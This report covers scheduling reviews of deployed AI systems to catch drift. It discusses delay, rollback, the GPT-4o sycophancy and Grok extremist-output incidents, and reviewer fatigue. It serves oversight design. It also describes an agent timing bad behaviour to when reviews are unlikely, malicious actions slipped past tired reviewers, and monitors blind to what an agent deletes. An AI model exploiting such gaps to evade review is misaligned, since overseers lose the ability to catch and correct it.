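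### When the measurement is too old

In *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025) prove that continuous monitoring cannot make up for latency, however long. They consider a deviation that grows at a rate a and a correction that is always proportional to the deviation L days earlier. Once L reaches 1/a, no correction strength can stabilise the loop. In case B, 1/a is 7.2 days.

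A rough argument shows where the limit comes from. Let the correction push x down by K times its old value per day. If x changes slowly, its old value is about x minus L times its rate of change, which gives

(1 − K × L) × (rate of change of x) ≈ (a − K) × x.

For x to shrink, K must again be larger than a. But K × L must also be below 1, or the left side changes sign and x grows. Both conditions can hold only if L is shorter than 1/a.

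Kunisch and Rodrigues also give the latency at which corrections of strength K fail: arccos(a/K) / √(K² − a²). In case B that is 6.8 days for K = 0.15, 5.6 for K = 0.2, 4.1 for K = 0.3 and 2.7 for K = 0.5. A team that responds to a slow process with stronger corrections therefore reduces the latency at which those corrections fail.

The effect of a delay depends on how fast deviations grow. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (2016) explains that a short stick is harder to balance on a fingertip than a long one because it falls faster, while the delay in the person's vision stays the same. Similarly, a two-day delay in correcting an AI system is fairly comfortable when deviations double every five days but hopeless when they double every day.

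Late feedback does little harm in some settings. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) analyses a controller that sets an oversight threshold from observed losses. If the losses arrive up to D rounds late, the guarantee on the average loss after t rounds worsens only by a term proportional to D/(t + 1), which shrinks as t grows. But the retailer's limit applies every day, and this guarantee covers only a running average, in which one bad week early on eventually counts for very little.

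### Over-correction

Reviewing more often can make a slow loop worse. Suppose the retailer starts reviewing case B when x is 1 point and, at each review, orders a correction equal to 80% of the measured deviation. Each review takes place just after any correction due that day takes effect. The table compares three versions of the schedule.

| Day | Daily review, latency 2 days | Daily review, latency 3 days | Review every 3 days, latency 3 days |
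|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 6 | −0.1 | −1.9 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 12 | −0.3 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| 15 | 0.2 | −1.7 | 0.2 |
| 18 | −0.1 | −5.1 | 0.1 |

With a two-day latency, the deviation x swings around zero and dies out. If the latency rises to three days on the same review schedule, each swing is about 60% larger than the last, and the assistant would be too generous with customers one week and too strict the next. Reviewing every three days at that latency makes the deviation shrink steadily instead.

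The daily schedule fails because the team corrects the same deviation several times. Before the first correction starts to work on day 3, the team orders corrections of 0.80, 0.92 and 1.06 points at three daily reviews. Each is reasonable given that day's measurement, but they add up to 2.8 points, while the deviation would have been only 1.5 points on day 3.

The team could also keep reviewing daily and order smaller corrections. The table gives the values of c that keep daily review of case B stable.

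| Latency | Correction fractions that work |
|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.15 to 1 |
| 3 days | 0.15 to 0.58 |
| 4 days | 0.15 to 0.39 |
| 5 days | 0.15 to 0.29 |
| 6 days | 0.15 to 0.22 |
| 7 days | 0.15 to 0.17 |
| 8 days | None |

The lower bound on correction size is the deviation's daily growth, which corrections have to outpace. The upper bound falls as latency rises, until no correction size works. Over-correction can happen even without self-reinforcing growth. Under steady drift with a three-day latency, the upper bound is 62%, so corrections of 80% would also cause growing swings.

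### Stability margins

A loop that is stable in theory may become unstable if a public holiday delays a release. Engineers therefore use stability margins to describe how much conditions can worsen before a loop becomes unstable. *An analytic interpolation approach to stability margins with emphasis on time delay* (2019) covers several of these margins. The delay margin is the smallest delay that destabilises the loop, and the gain margin describes how much the correction strength can change before the loop becomes unstable.

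With daily review, a two-day latency and c = 0.8, the retailer's loop fails if corrections turn out 25% stronger than intended or if latency grows by one day. With c = 0.4, corrections can be up to two and a half times as strong as intended before the loop fails, and it still works with a three-day latency. The weaker correction also shrinks deviations faster, by about 37% a day instead of 11%, because it avoids the swings.

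*Classical Stability Margins by PID Control* (2023) finds that integral action, the usual way to remove a lasting offset, has no effect on the largest achievable gain margin for a system with a single growing deviation.

### Counting the corrections already on their way

The simplest way to prevent over-correction is for the team to subtract corrections it has already ordered but that haven't started to work before it orders another. In the failing example, the team finds 1.15 points on day 1, subtracts the 0.80 already ordered, and orders 80% of the remaining 0.35. With this rule, daily review at a three-day latency becomes stable, and x falls from 0.7 points on day 3 to 0.2 on day 7.

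A better version also allows for growth. Karafyllis and Krstic (2010), in *Nonlinear Stabilization under Sampled and Delayed Measurements*, design a controller around a predictor. The predictor starts from the latest measurement, adds the effect of every correction that has been ordered but has not yet taken effect, and calculates where the system will be when a new correction takes effect. The controller then responds to that forecast instead of the old reading. In the retailer's case, the forecast at the day 0 review would be a deviation of 1.52 points on day 3, and the correction ordered would be 80% of that. By day 4 the deviation would be 0.07 points.

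Karafyllis and Krstic prove that such a controller can stabilise a broad class of systems however long the delays are, provided a controller exists for the system without delay. When a correction stays fixed between reviews, they also require the delay before it takes effect to be a whole number of review intervals. A fix that takes three days would meet this condition with reviews every day or every three days, but not every two days.

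The 7.2-day limit applies to corrections that simply follow an old measurement. A correction based on a forecast can work beyond that limit, but only if the forecast is accurate. Suppose L is eight days and the retailer reviews every eight days. If it forecasts that deviations double every five days, it expects each point to grow to 3.03 by the time the correction takes effect, so it orders a correction of 3.03 points for every point it measures. If the true doubling time is four days, each point grows to 4, and the correction leaves 0.97 points, barely less than the original deviation. If the doubling time is even slightly shorter, the deviation grows.

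The length of the delay also has to be known. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (2018) considers the harder task of finding one controller that works for every delay from zero up to some maximum. If the system is stable on its own, that maximum is infinite, because a controller that does nothing works for any delay. For unstable systems, the 2019 paper on margins reports an upper bound on the maximum for linear controllers with fixed rules, and describes the exact value as unsolved. A retailer whose fixes take anywhere from one day to ten would therefore benefit from making that time predictable before relying on forecasts.

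### Rolling back

A rollback avoids over-correction because it restores the approved version whatever the last review measured. If three reviews in a row order a rollback, the retailer restores the same version three times and does no harm. A rollback still takes time to take effect, so the retailer has to order it before x reaches the limit.

In the worst case, reviewers measure x just below the trigger and order a rollback only at the next review, T days later. The rollback then takes L days to work, so the trigger must leave room for T + L days of drift. With reviews every two days and a two-day latency, the trigger is 3.2 points in case A and 2.3 in case B, and sampling error is a reason to set it lower.

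Rollback can also skip most of the chain of steps. Kumar points out that mobile networks prepare for a change of radio cell in advance, so a short command can make the switch, and suggests treating AI models the same way. The retailer could keep the approved version tested and ready, and decide beforehand what result will trigger its return. This removes diagnosis, decision, building and testing from the delay, and cuts the illustrative 48 hours to 16. Kumar also recommends that each node be able to fall back by itself if coordination with the rest of the network fails. Similarly, the retailer's assistant could return to its approved version whenever a scheduled review produces no result.

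Engineers also have to roll back the system's parts together. If they restore last month's model but leave this month's instructions in place, they will be running a combination nobody has tested.

Some effects of drift survive a rollback. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where errors enter an agent's work, distinguishes two. In contamination, the agent keeps a deviated state and reuses it. In external impact, restoring the agent doesn't undo consequences in the world. A restored assistant might still read notes that the drifted one stored, and customers who were promised refunds by the drifted one will still expect them. The retailer has to clean up both separately, and L doesn't include the time this takes.

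### Two incidents from the companies' own accounts

Few organisations publish the times needed to reconstruct this chain. OpenAI and xAI did so in 2025, after updates that made their chatbots behave badly. Both incidents were abrupt changes, so they are better evidence of how companies react than of how they detect a gradual shift.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Staff monitored early use and by Sunday had concluded that the model was behaving badly. Late that night they changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

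The second incident involved Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. According to xAI's account, posted on X and reproduced on the web page *groks instructies*, a change in the software around the model added a set of old instructions to Grok's prompt at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. They included instructions to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not be afraid to offend people. Grok then echoed extremist posts, and according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), it produced antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. xAI noticed the problem the next morning and disabled Grok on X at 3:13 p.m.

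| Stage | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Grok, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Change goes live | 24 to 25 April | 7 July, about 11 p.m. |
| Company recognises the problem | By Sunday 27 April | Morning of 8 July |
| First action | Prompt change, late on 27 April | Grok disabled on X, 8 July, 3:13 p.m. |
| Fuller correction | Rollback, 28 April, taking about a day | Old instructions deleted, then tests; no time given |
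| Time to recognise the problem | About 2 days after the rollout ended | At most 13 hours |
| Time from recognition to first action | Under a day | At least 3 hours |

For GPT-4o, recognition and reaction each took about two days, with reaction measured to the end of the rollback. Detection was slow partly because none of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy. The update did well on the tests OpenAI ran, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were good. In the detection formula, the tests carried no information about this shift, so running them more often would not have helped.

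xAI's account shows why diagnosis shouldn't hold up the first action. To find the cause, its staff ran experiments to isolate which lines of the instructions were responsible. Switching Grok off didn't require that knowledge. They later deleted the instructions, and tested the repair on simulations of the posts that had caused the trouble. Neither step dealt with what Grok had already published. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported about three hours after the shutdown that the company was still removing posts.

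OpenAI also separated the quick fix, a rollback, from the lasting one. Its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, listed work that would continue after the rollback, including changes to training techniques and system prompts.

In both cases the behaviour was unacceptable as soon as the change went live, so the escape time was close to zero and no review after release could have caught the problem in time. Only better tests before release, or a faster shutdown, would have reduced the harm. The sudden change was also easier to correct, because a recent release was an obvious possible cause and an earlier version or setting could be restored. When an assistant has drifted a little every day for three weeks, there is no such obvious cause. The retailer's two-day latency is about as long as OpenAI took from recognising the problem to completing the rollback, and OpenAI didn't have to build a new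 model first.

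## Scheduling reviews when human attention is limited

If its reviewers had nothing else to do, the retailer could review its assistant every day and stay within every safe interval calculated for it. At the companies that build the most capable models, people already see very little of what the models do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work each week, and that people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people read at most about one in a million of all transcripts.

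### The cheapest interval

Suppose a review costs the retailer $2,000 in staff time, and each point of deviation costs it $200 a day in refunds it should not have paid. Under steady drift with complete corrections, x rises from zero to vT between reviews, so it averages vT/2. If R is the cost of a review and h is the harm per point per day, then

cost per day = R/T + h × vT/2.

A longer interval makes the review cost smaller and the harm larger. The product of the two terms is the same for every T, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. Setting R/T equal to h × vT/2 gives

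T = √( 2R / (h × v) ).

In case A, where v is 0.2 points a day, the cheapest interval is √(4,000/40) = 10 days. The retailer then spends $200 a day on reviews and loses $200 a day to drift. If the assistant drifted four times as fast, the cheapest interval would only halve, to 5 days.

| Drift rate (points a day) | Cheapest interval | Total cost a day | Peak deviation | Longest safe interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
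| 0.05 | 20 days | $200 | 1 point | 80 days |
| 0.2 | 10 days | $400 | 2 points | 20 days |
| 0.8 | 5 days | $800 | 4 points | 5 days |
| 1.6 | 3.5 days | $1,131 | 5.7 points | 2.5 days |

When the drift rate doubles, the longest safe interval between reviews halves, but the cheapest interval gets only about 29% shorter. Above 0.8 points a day, the cheapest schedule would let x exceed 4 points, so the retailer has to review more often than that schedule calls for.

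Errors in the review interval have a modest effect on cost. Reviewing every 7 or 14 days instead of every 10 raises the daily cost by about 6%, and reviewing every 5 or 20 days raises it by 25%. Errors matter more for keeping x within its limit. If the true drift rate is 0.8 and the retailer keeps its ten-day schedule, it pays $1,000 a day instead of $800, but x peaks at 8 points.

Latency does not change the cheapest interval, because a two-day delay adds 0.4 points to the average deviation, or $80 a day, however often the retailer reviews. Partial corrections shorten the interval, to 8.2 days if each removes 80% of the deviation. The square-root rule also assumes that harm grows in proportion to the deviation x. If harm grew with the square of x, drift four times as fast would cut a ten-day interval to four days.

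The formula can also be used to work out what an existing schedule implies about the cost of a review. Reviewing every T days is the cheapest choice only if one review costs as much as vT²/2 point-days of deviation, which is 10 point-days for the ten-day schedule. A retailer that reviewed case A every 90 days would be acting as if a review cost as much as 810 point-days, or $162,000. Such a retailer would have either badly underpriced the harm or never done the calculation. Some harms, such as giving a stranger a customer's address, have no sensible price, and the formula should not be used to trade them against staff time.

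Engineers have long made this kind of trade-off. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) cites mathematical models of inspection intervals for railway tracks, drains and factories that balance the labour of inspecting against repairs and downtime.

A team that looks after several systems can divide its time by the same reasoning. If a point of deviation does equal harm in each system, total harm is lowest when each system gets reviews in proportion to the square root of its drift rate. Suppose the retailer has a second assistant that drifts at 0.8 points a day, and its team can manage three reviews every 15 days. The best division is one review for the slow assistant and two for the fast one, which then reaches 6 points between reviews. Keeping both under 4 points would take 3.75 reviews every 15 days, which is more than the team can manage.

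### When the work has an end

Some AI systems work on tasks that finish, such as writing a report or building a web page. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, ask when a person who has time for only a few reviews should make them. In their model, an agent produces a piece of work in a fixed number of stages without knowing exactly what the person wants. They make these assumptions:

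- What the person wants at later stages does not depend on the agent's drafts.
- The agent's expected error grows with the number of stages since the last review, and it grows in the same way after an early review as after a late one.
- A review cuts the error in the stages since the previous review to a fixed fraction, κ.
- Later reviews cost more, because the reviewer has to read a longer draft.

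Under these assumptions, the gaps between reviews in the best schedule never get shorter as the work proceeds. Luo and Ding call this the nonuniformity principle. It doesn't apply to the stretch after the last review.

If every review took the same amount of attention, the best schedule would space reviews almost evenly. Suppose the error is 1 one stage after a review, 2 after two stages, and so on. Two gaps of three stages then accumulate 12 units of error, whereas a gap of one and a gap of five accumulate 16. But the draft grows at each stage, so later reviews take more attention, and lengthening an early gap delays every review after it. The best schedule therefore has shorter gaps at the start. If the attention needed rises steeply enough, the best schedule places all the reviews in the opening stages.

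Luo and Ding also give an algorithm for the case where the person's requirements change as a random walk and the burden of a review is proportional to the length of the draft. It needs κ and a second number, η, which compares the burden of reading one more stage with the uncertainty it adds.

1. Put one stage before each review and none after the last review.
2. Calculate the price of adding a stage in each possible place. In a gap that already has d stages, the price is κ × (d + 1) plus η for every review that would move back. After the last review, where nobody corrects the work, it is d + 1.
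3. Add a stage where the price is lowest, and repeat until no stages remain.

With ten stages, three reviews, κ = 0.2 and η = 0.4, the first spare stage would add a loss of 1.6 before the first review, 1.2 before the second, 0.8 before the third, or 1.0 after the last. It therefore goes before the third review, where it adds the least. Once all seven spare stages are placed, the reviews fall after stages 1, 4 and 9.

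Luo and Ding tested six schedules on two kinds of work, each with ten stages. In one experiment, an agent wrote the related-work sections for 40 conference papers from only their titles and abstracts. In the other, an agent built ten web pages from short prompts. In both, a language model played the human reviewer and could see the real section or a document describing the intended design. Language models also judged the results on a scale of 1 to 10.

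| Reviews after stages | Gaps | Quality, related work | Text read (tokens) | Quality, web pages | Review cost, web pages (sum of stage numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.93 | 0 | 4.36 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 4.86 | 511 | 6.21 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 4.94 | 819 | 7.74 | 10 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 1, 3, 5 | 5.06 | 1,122 | 7.04 | 14 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 2, 3, 3 | 5.01 | 1,180 | 7.56 | 15 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 7, 1, 1 | 5.05 | 1,797 | 6.58 | 24 |

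Luo and Ding conclude that the schedules with the best balance of quality and cost all follow the principle, but the evidence is thinner than that suggests. Only the last schedule in the table breaks the principle, since even the one they call "uniform" has gaps of 2, 3 and 3. In the related-work experiment, the five schedules with reviews differ by at most 0.2 points, about the size of the standard errors. That experiment shows that some review is much better than none, and that late reviews involve more reading, which was true by construction. The web-page experiment shows a real loss from leaving all the reviews until late, but it also shows a loss from doing them all at the start, and it had only ten tasks.

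Other evidence supports checking early in finite tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs and placed the original fault at a median of 18% of the way through the run. The symptom typically appeared after a further 67% of the run.

Zhou and colleagues studied the same choice with 48 people who supervised simulated agents and fixed mistakes planted in the agents' work. Their model balances the time a person spends confirming the agent's work against the time needed to trace an error back to the last confirmed step and redo everything after it. Compared with a single check at the end, checks scheduled by the model cut the average task time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them. Nearly all the saving came from tasks with early errors, which took about 29% less time. Tasks with errors in the middle took about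 2% less time, and the extra checks made tasks with late errors 4.5% slower. The model assumes that a person who checks a step can tell whether it is wrong, so it can't be used to work out how many checks a careless reviewer would need.

In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a system's reliability to decide how far apart to space reviews. If each unit of work is correct with probability p, a run of n units is entirely correct with probability at least pⁿ. With p = 0.95, that probability stays above 50% for up to 13 units, so they would put checks at most 13 units apart. A 50% target is lenient, and a 90% target would allow only two units between checks. They also recommend a check before any irreversible action, regardless of the schedule.

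A deployed assistant has no last stage, and the main reason for growing gaps doesn't apply to it, because reviewing 114 answers takes the same effort on day 300 as on day 10. When later reviews take no more effort than early ones, Luo and Ding find that the gaps should be nearly equal, as in an ordinary calendar schedule. There is still a case for short gaps just after approval or a major update, because the retailer then knows least about how fast the new version drifts, but this reason is unrelated to the length of the draft.

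### Reviews that a signal starts

Calendar reviews happen on schedule whether or not anything has changed, while the timing of triggered reviews depends on a measured signal. The advantage of triggered reviews is easiest to calculate for random drift, as in case C, if each correction immediately returns x to zero.

When reviews happen every T days, the mean of x² rises from 0 just after one correction to σ²T just before the next, where σ is the standard deviation of one day's drift. Its average over the interval is σ²T/2.

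Now suppose software monitors x continuously and starts a correction whenever x reaches D points above or below zero. We can derive the average of x² in three steps.

1. In a random walk, x² grows by σ² a day on average, so x takes D²/σ² days on average to reach D.
2. The fourth power, x⁴, grows by 6σ²x² a day on average. It goes from 0 to D⁴ in every cycle, so the total of x² over a cycle averages D⁴/(6σ²).
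3. Dividing this total by the average length of a cycle gives an average x² of D²/6.

The two schedules make the same number of corrections when T = D²/σ². The triggered average is then σ²T/6, one third of the calendar average. The control theorists Åström and Bernhardsson made this comparison, and later work such as *On Event-Based Sampling for LQG-Optimal Control* (2017) cites it.

With σ = 0.4 and a trigger at 1 point, the retailer would correct the assistant every 6.25 days on average. The average of x² would be 0.17, compared with 0.5 for a calendar schedule with the same number of corrections. The calendar schedule would need a correction about every two days to match the trigger.

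Delay reduces the trigger's advantage over the calendar. If corrections take two days and the team allows for corrections already in progress, both averages rise by 0.32, and the calendar's average is then only 1.7 times the trigger's. The trigger has no advantage when x drifts steadily at a known rate, because the retailer can calculate in advance when x will reach any given level. When the rate is unknown, a trigger adjusts to it. A trigger set at 2 points would start a review after 10 days if x drifted by 0.2 points a day, and after 2.5 days if it drifted by 0.8 points a day.

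Calling in reviewers on an automatic signal requires constant measurement, and the signal can be wrong. Suppose software tests 114 answers a day and calls the reviewers whenever the measured breach rate is at least 2 points above the approved rate, which takes four breaches. An assistant that hasn't changed would produce four or more on 2.8% of days, so reviewers would be called unnecessarily about ten times a year. After a real shift of 2 points, the software would call them on only 45% of days. A CUSUM, which adds up evidence from one day to the next, is a much better trigger. With the threshold already calculated for the retailer, daily tests would produce a false alarm about once in two years.

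The quality of the signal also determines how much human work a trigger saves. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records, where some verdicts stand and others go to a clinician. GPT-5.4 alone was right on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. For agent and clinician together to reach 76% reliability, clinicians had to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 29.6% with Sonnet 5. GPT-5.4 therefore needed 96 more reviews per thousand cases despite nearly equal accuracy, presumably because its errors are harder to pick out. Chatrath and colleagues assumed the clinicians' accuracy instead of measuring it, so both review rates could be higher if clinicians are tired.

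Nagaraj proposes a rule for when a model that updates itself should write to its audit log. The system adds up the KL divergence between successive versions and records an entry each time the total since the last entry passes a threshold. Entries therefore become more frequent as the model changes faster, and stop if it stops changing. A long gap between entries is suspicious if the operator expected the model to keep learning.

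Like any sum over neighbouring versions, this trigger can miss steady drift. With a threshold of 0.005 per test question, a one-day jump in the breach rate from 1% to 3% would produce an entry, but a climb from 1% to 5% in twenty equal daily steps would not.

*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold to stop a system outright. The researchers had Qwen3-8B, an open model, repeatedly improve its work on 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthfulness, for up to 20 cycles. They combined four measures of how far the output had moved into one index, with most weight on changes in meaning, and halted a task if the index passed 0.44. They also halted a task when quality stopped improving, when a cycle satisfied none of the set constraints, or when the risk of losing earlier gains grew too high.

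The index averaged between 0.32 and 0.35 in the three domains, well below the threshold, yet the truthfulness tasks produced 170 constraint violations, 91 of them fabrications. Because a drift index can stay low while the output violates constraints, the retailer also needs to count violations directly.

A trigger can respond only to what it measures, so one built on OpenAI's pre-release tests would never have fired during the GPT-4o episode. Nagaraj concludes that continuous logging can reduce the need for periodic audits but never replace them. The retailer would do best to use both a CUSUM on daily tests to start urgent reviews and a calendar to guarantee a thorough look at everything else. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent able to predict what its overseers won't inspect could time its bad behaviour accordingly, so some of the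 calendar reviews should be unannounced.

### What reviewers miss

The cost formula treats every review as equally good. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people catch an AI agent's mistakes. Thirty-six participants each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In some tasks the agent's code was correct, in some it visibly failed the supplied checks, and in others it had a defect that the checks didn't reveal. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

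Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 cases, but much of it, such as rerunning the supplied example, was too general to expose the defect. In five cases they produced output that showed the defect but didn't recognise it.

Participants' vigilance seemed to fade quickly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is suggestive at best.

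Participants fixed 18 of 35 hidden defects in the second half of the session, up from 10 of 36 in the first. Between the halves, they saw how their first three solutions had done, and one said this suggested "a trap in the questions". The feedback may well have helped, though practice could explain some of the gain. The study did not test fatigue.

Li and colleagues consider a task of 100 units with eight checks, each of which corrects an existing error 99% of the time. The risk that at least one check leaves an error in place is then at most 3.8%. If each check corrected only 39% of errors, the same formula would put that limit at 94%.

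The evidence that people get worse at reviewing as the volume grows is less direct. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) compared reviews of code written by AI agents and by people in the same software projects. Reviewers approved 30.7% of the agents' submissions in January 2025 and 41.7% in July. Their approval of human submissions fell from 37.8% to 29.1% between January and June, so they were not becoming more lenient toward all submissions. The pattern fits growing trust in agents, but improvements in the agents' code could also explain it.

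Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who tires. The reviewer judges perfectly up to a set capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents, using a risk score to choose which ones the reviewer had to approve. With a capacity of 25 reviews, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending 64% of the actions let 42% through. Sending even fewer raised that share again, because the software then allowed too many dangerous actions without review.

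These results follow from the assumed tiring curve, as Turan acknowledges, and nobody has fitted such a curve to real reviewers of AI agents. The simulation still shows how an attacker could exploit a reviewer's fatigue. When the software sent most routine actions to the simulated reviewer, a malicious action hidden among 50 harmless ones got approval 40% of the time. When it sent only a quarter of them, the reviewer stayed fresh and the attack failed.

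Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" in a way that goes beyond tiredness within a session. People who mostly approve an AI system's work get less practice at doing the work, and so lose the skill they need to judge it. The case for long-term loss of skill among reviewers of AI agents is plausible but still mostly an inference, because it draws mainly on research into automation and the use of AI for other tasks.

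They also describe a feedback loop that resembles case B. If developers train a system on its reviewers' approvals, a tired reviewer who approves anything fluent teaches the system to be fluent, which makes the next version easier to approve without reading closely. If a retailer's assistant learned from its reviewers' scores, the review process itself would be a source of drift.

Tired reviewers can also hide drift. Suppose reviewers accurately measured the approved breach rate of 1% when they were fresh, but months later the same people miss 60% of breaches. A true rate of 3% would then look like 1.2%, and the assistant would appear to have barely drifted.

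The retailer can check for this by planting errors, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. If it mixes 50 known breaches into a month's reviews and the reviewers find 20, their catch rate is about 40%, with a 95% range of roughly 26% to 54%. The retailer can respond to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest fixed limits on session length and having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's. They warn that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure may stop being a good one once it is used to judge staff.

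More frequent review therefore helps less if the same few people do it. Under the square-root rule, the retailer might need to double its reviews, but if that makes reviewers careless, it will gain less than the formula predicts. It would do better to first shorten the reviews by scoring answers automatically, so that people judge only the answers the software can't settle.

### Checking effort against drift

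Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic model of the same shortage. They assume that the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power grows, while the cost of checking the result stays tied to human time. The gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens, which increases the pressure towards drift. Alignment in their model needs continual maintenance. Any fixed amount of human oversight can sustain alignment only up to a frontier, beyond which alignment decays unless people check more or get better tools for checking.

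A simplified calculation shows how such a balance works. Suppose that each day drift spoils a share d of an assistant's good behaviour, and checking repairs a share e of its bad behaviour. If A is the share of behaviour that is good, A stops changing when the two amounts are equal:

d × A = e × (1 − A), which gives A = e / (e + d).

When d is 1% and e is 9%, the assistant settles at 90% good behaviour. If d doubles and checking stays the same, it settles at 82%, and the retailer has to double its checking to get back to 90%. If the assistant handles ten times as many conversations with the same reviewers, e might fall to 0.9%, and good behaviour would settle at 47%.

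Catalini and colleagues expect checking capacity to shrink as the need for it grows. People learn to judge work by doing routine versions of it, so automating junior jobs reduces the number of future experts. They also warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence when both systems share the same blind spots. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not measure how fast drift or checking capacity changes.

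They also argue that firms will find it profitable to deploy systems nobody has checked, because much of the resulting harm falls on others. A firm applying the square-root rule will naturally count only its own losses in h. If three-quarters of the harm from the retailer's assistant falls on customers, the retailer's cheapest interval is twice as long as the cheapest interval for the retailer and its customers combined. Making the retailer liable for its customers' losses would give it a reason to review twice as often.

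## When more frequent review does not help

Some losses would not shrink even if the retailer reviewed its assistant twice as often, because some harm is done before anyone can review it and some changes never show up in tests. Drift can also make reviews less reliable.

### Acts that nobody can undo

No later review can undo the leak of a customer's home address, and Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of this point. They model a catastrophe as an irreversible event that takes no time and strikes at random, at an average rate of Λ per day. The chance of at least one such event in H days is

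1 − e^(−Λ × H).

Suppose the approved assistant leaks an address about once every 1,000 days. The chance of a leak within a year is then 1 − e^(−0.365), or about 31%, whether the retailer reviews the assistant daily or never. In a simulation, Nagaraj and Lee varied the number of monitors and their alarm threshold, schedule and power to intervene, and the probability of a catastrophe changed by at most 0.004. The design guaranteed this result, because the program drew the time of the catastrophe independently of the monitoring.

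The proof assumes "commit exogeneity", which means that the rate Λ depends only on which actions the agent is able to take, and nothing monitors or operators do while the agent runs can change it. A drifting assistant may well violate this assumption. If it becomes careless about refunds, it may also become careless about addresses, and correcting it would then make leaks rarer. Suppose each point of x adds another leak per 1,000 days. In case A, with complete corrections, the yearly chance of a leak would be as follows.

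| Review interval | Average deviation | Chance of a leak in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 2 points | 67% |
| 10 days | 1 point | 52% |
| 1 day | 0.1 points | 33% |
| Never any deviation | 0 | 31% |

Under this weaker assumption, frequent review removes the risk that drift added, but not the 31% that the assistant already had on the day of approval.

To reduce that part, the retailer has to change what the assistant can do. Nagaraj and Lee point out that careful organisations already work this way. A trading desk sets a hard cap on order size at the gateway every order passes through, so its agent cannot send an oversized order. The operator of a coding agent withdraws the agent's credentials for the live system instead of watching how it uses them. Similarly, an assistant with no access to the address database can't leak addresses from it, however far it drifts.

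Another solution is to delay the action. If the retailer holds every large refund for a day before paying it, a check during that day can still stop a wrong one. Nagaraj and Lee count such delays as prevention, because someone has to build them in beforehand. A delay helps only if detection and reaction together take less time than the hold, so a one-day hold with a fortnightly review stops almost no wrong refunds.

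### Change that no test shows

Some drift is gradual and reversible but does not affect anything the reviewers measure. Nagaraj and Lee describe a coding agent whose monitors all count its destructive operations, such as deletions, but do not record what it deletes. If the agent switches from deleting files in a scratch copy to deleting them in the main code base at the same rate, the count does not change. Adding more counters or reading them every hour does not help the operator, who needs a monitor that records which files are deleted. In a simulation of this kind of change, the monitors' estimate of the probability that something was wrong stayed at its starting value of 50%.

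Monitors can detect a hidden change later if it affects something they measure. Suppose the retailer's assistant starts inventing exceptions to company rules, and no test question covers this. The invented exceptions eventually lead to more forbidden refunds, which the test does count. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the signal from a directly measured change grows in proportion to time, while the signal from a change one step removed from the measurement grows with the square of time, so it is very weak at first. If the team keeps pushing the refund rate back down, it also removes the only visible sign of the invented exceptions.

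Adding monitors also helps less than one would expect when they make the same mistakes. Suppose each of N automatic scorers estimates the breach rate with a variance of σ², and the errors of any two scorers have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is

σ² × ( r + (1 − r)/N ).

With r = 0.3, five scorers reduce the variance to 44% of a single scorer's and a hundred reduce it to 31%, but no number of scorers reduces it below 30%. Reviewing more often also doesn't remove a shared error that is the same at every review. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of five monitors that all read the same audit log, so one forged log corrupts the results of all five. The retailer would do better with two scorers that use different evidence, such as one that reads conversations and one that checks which refunds the company paid.

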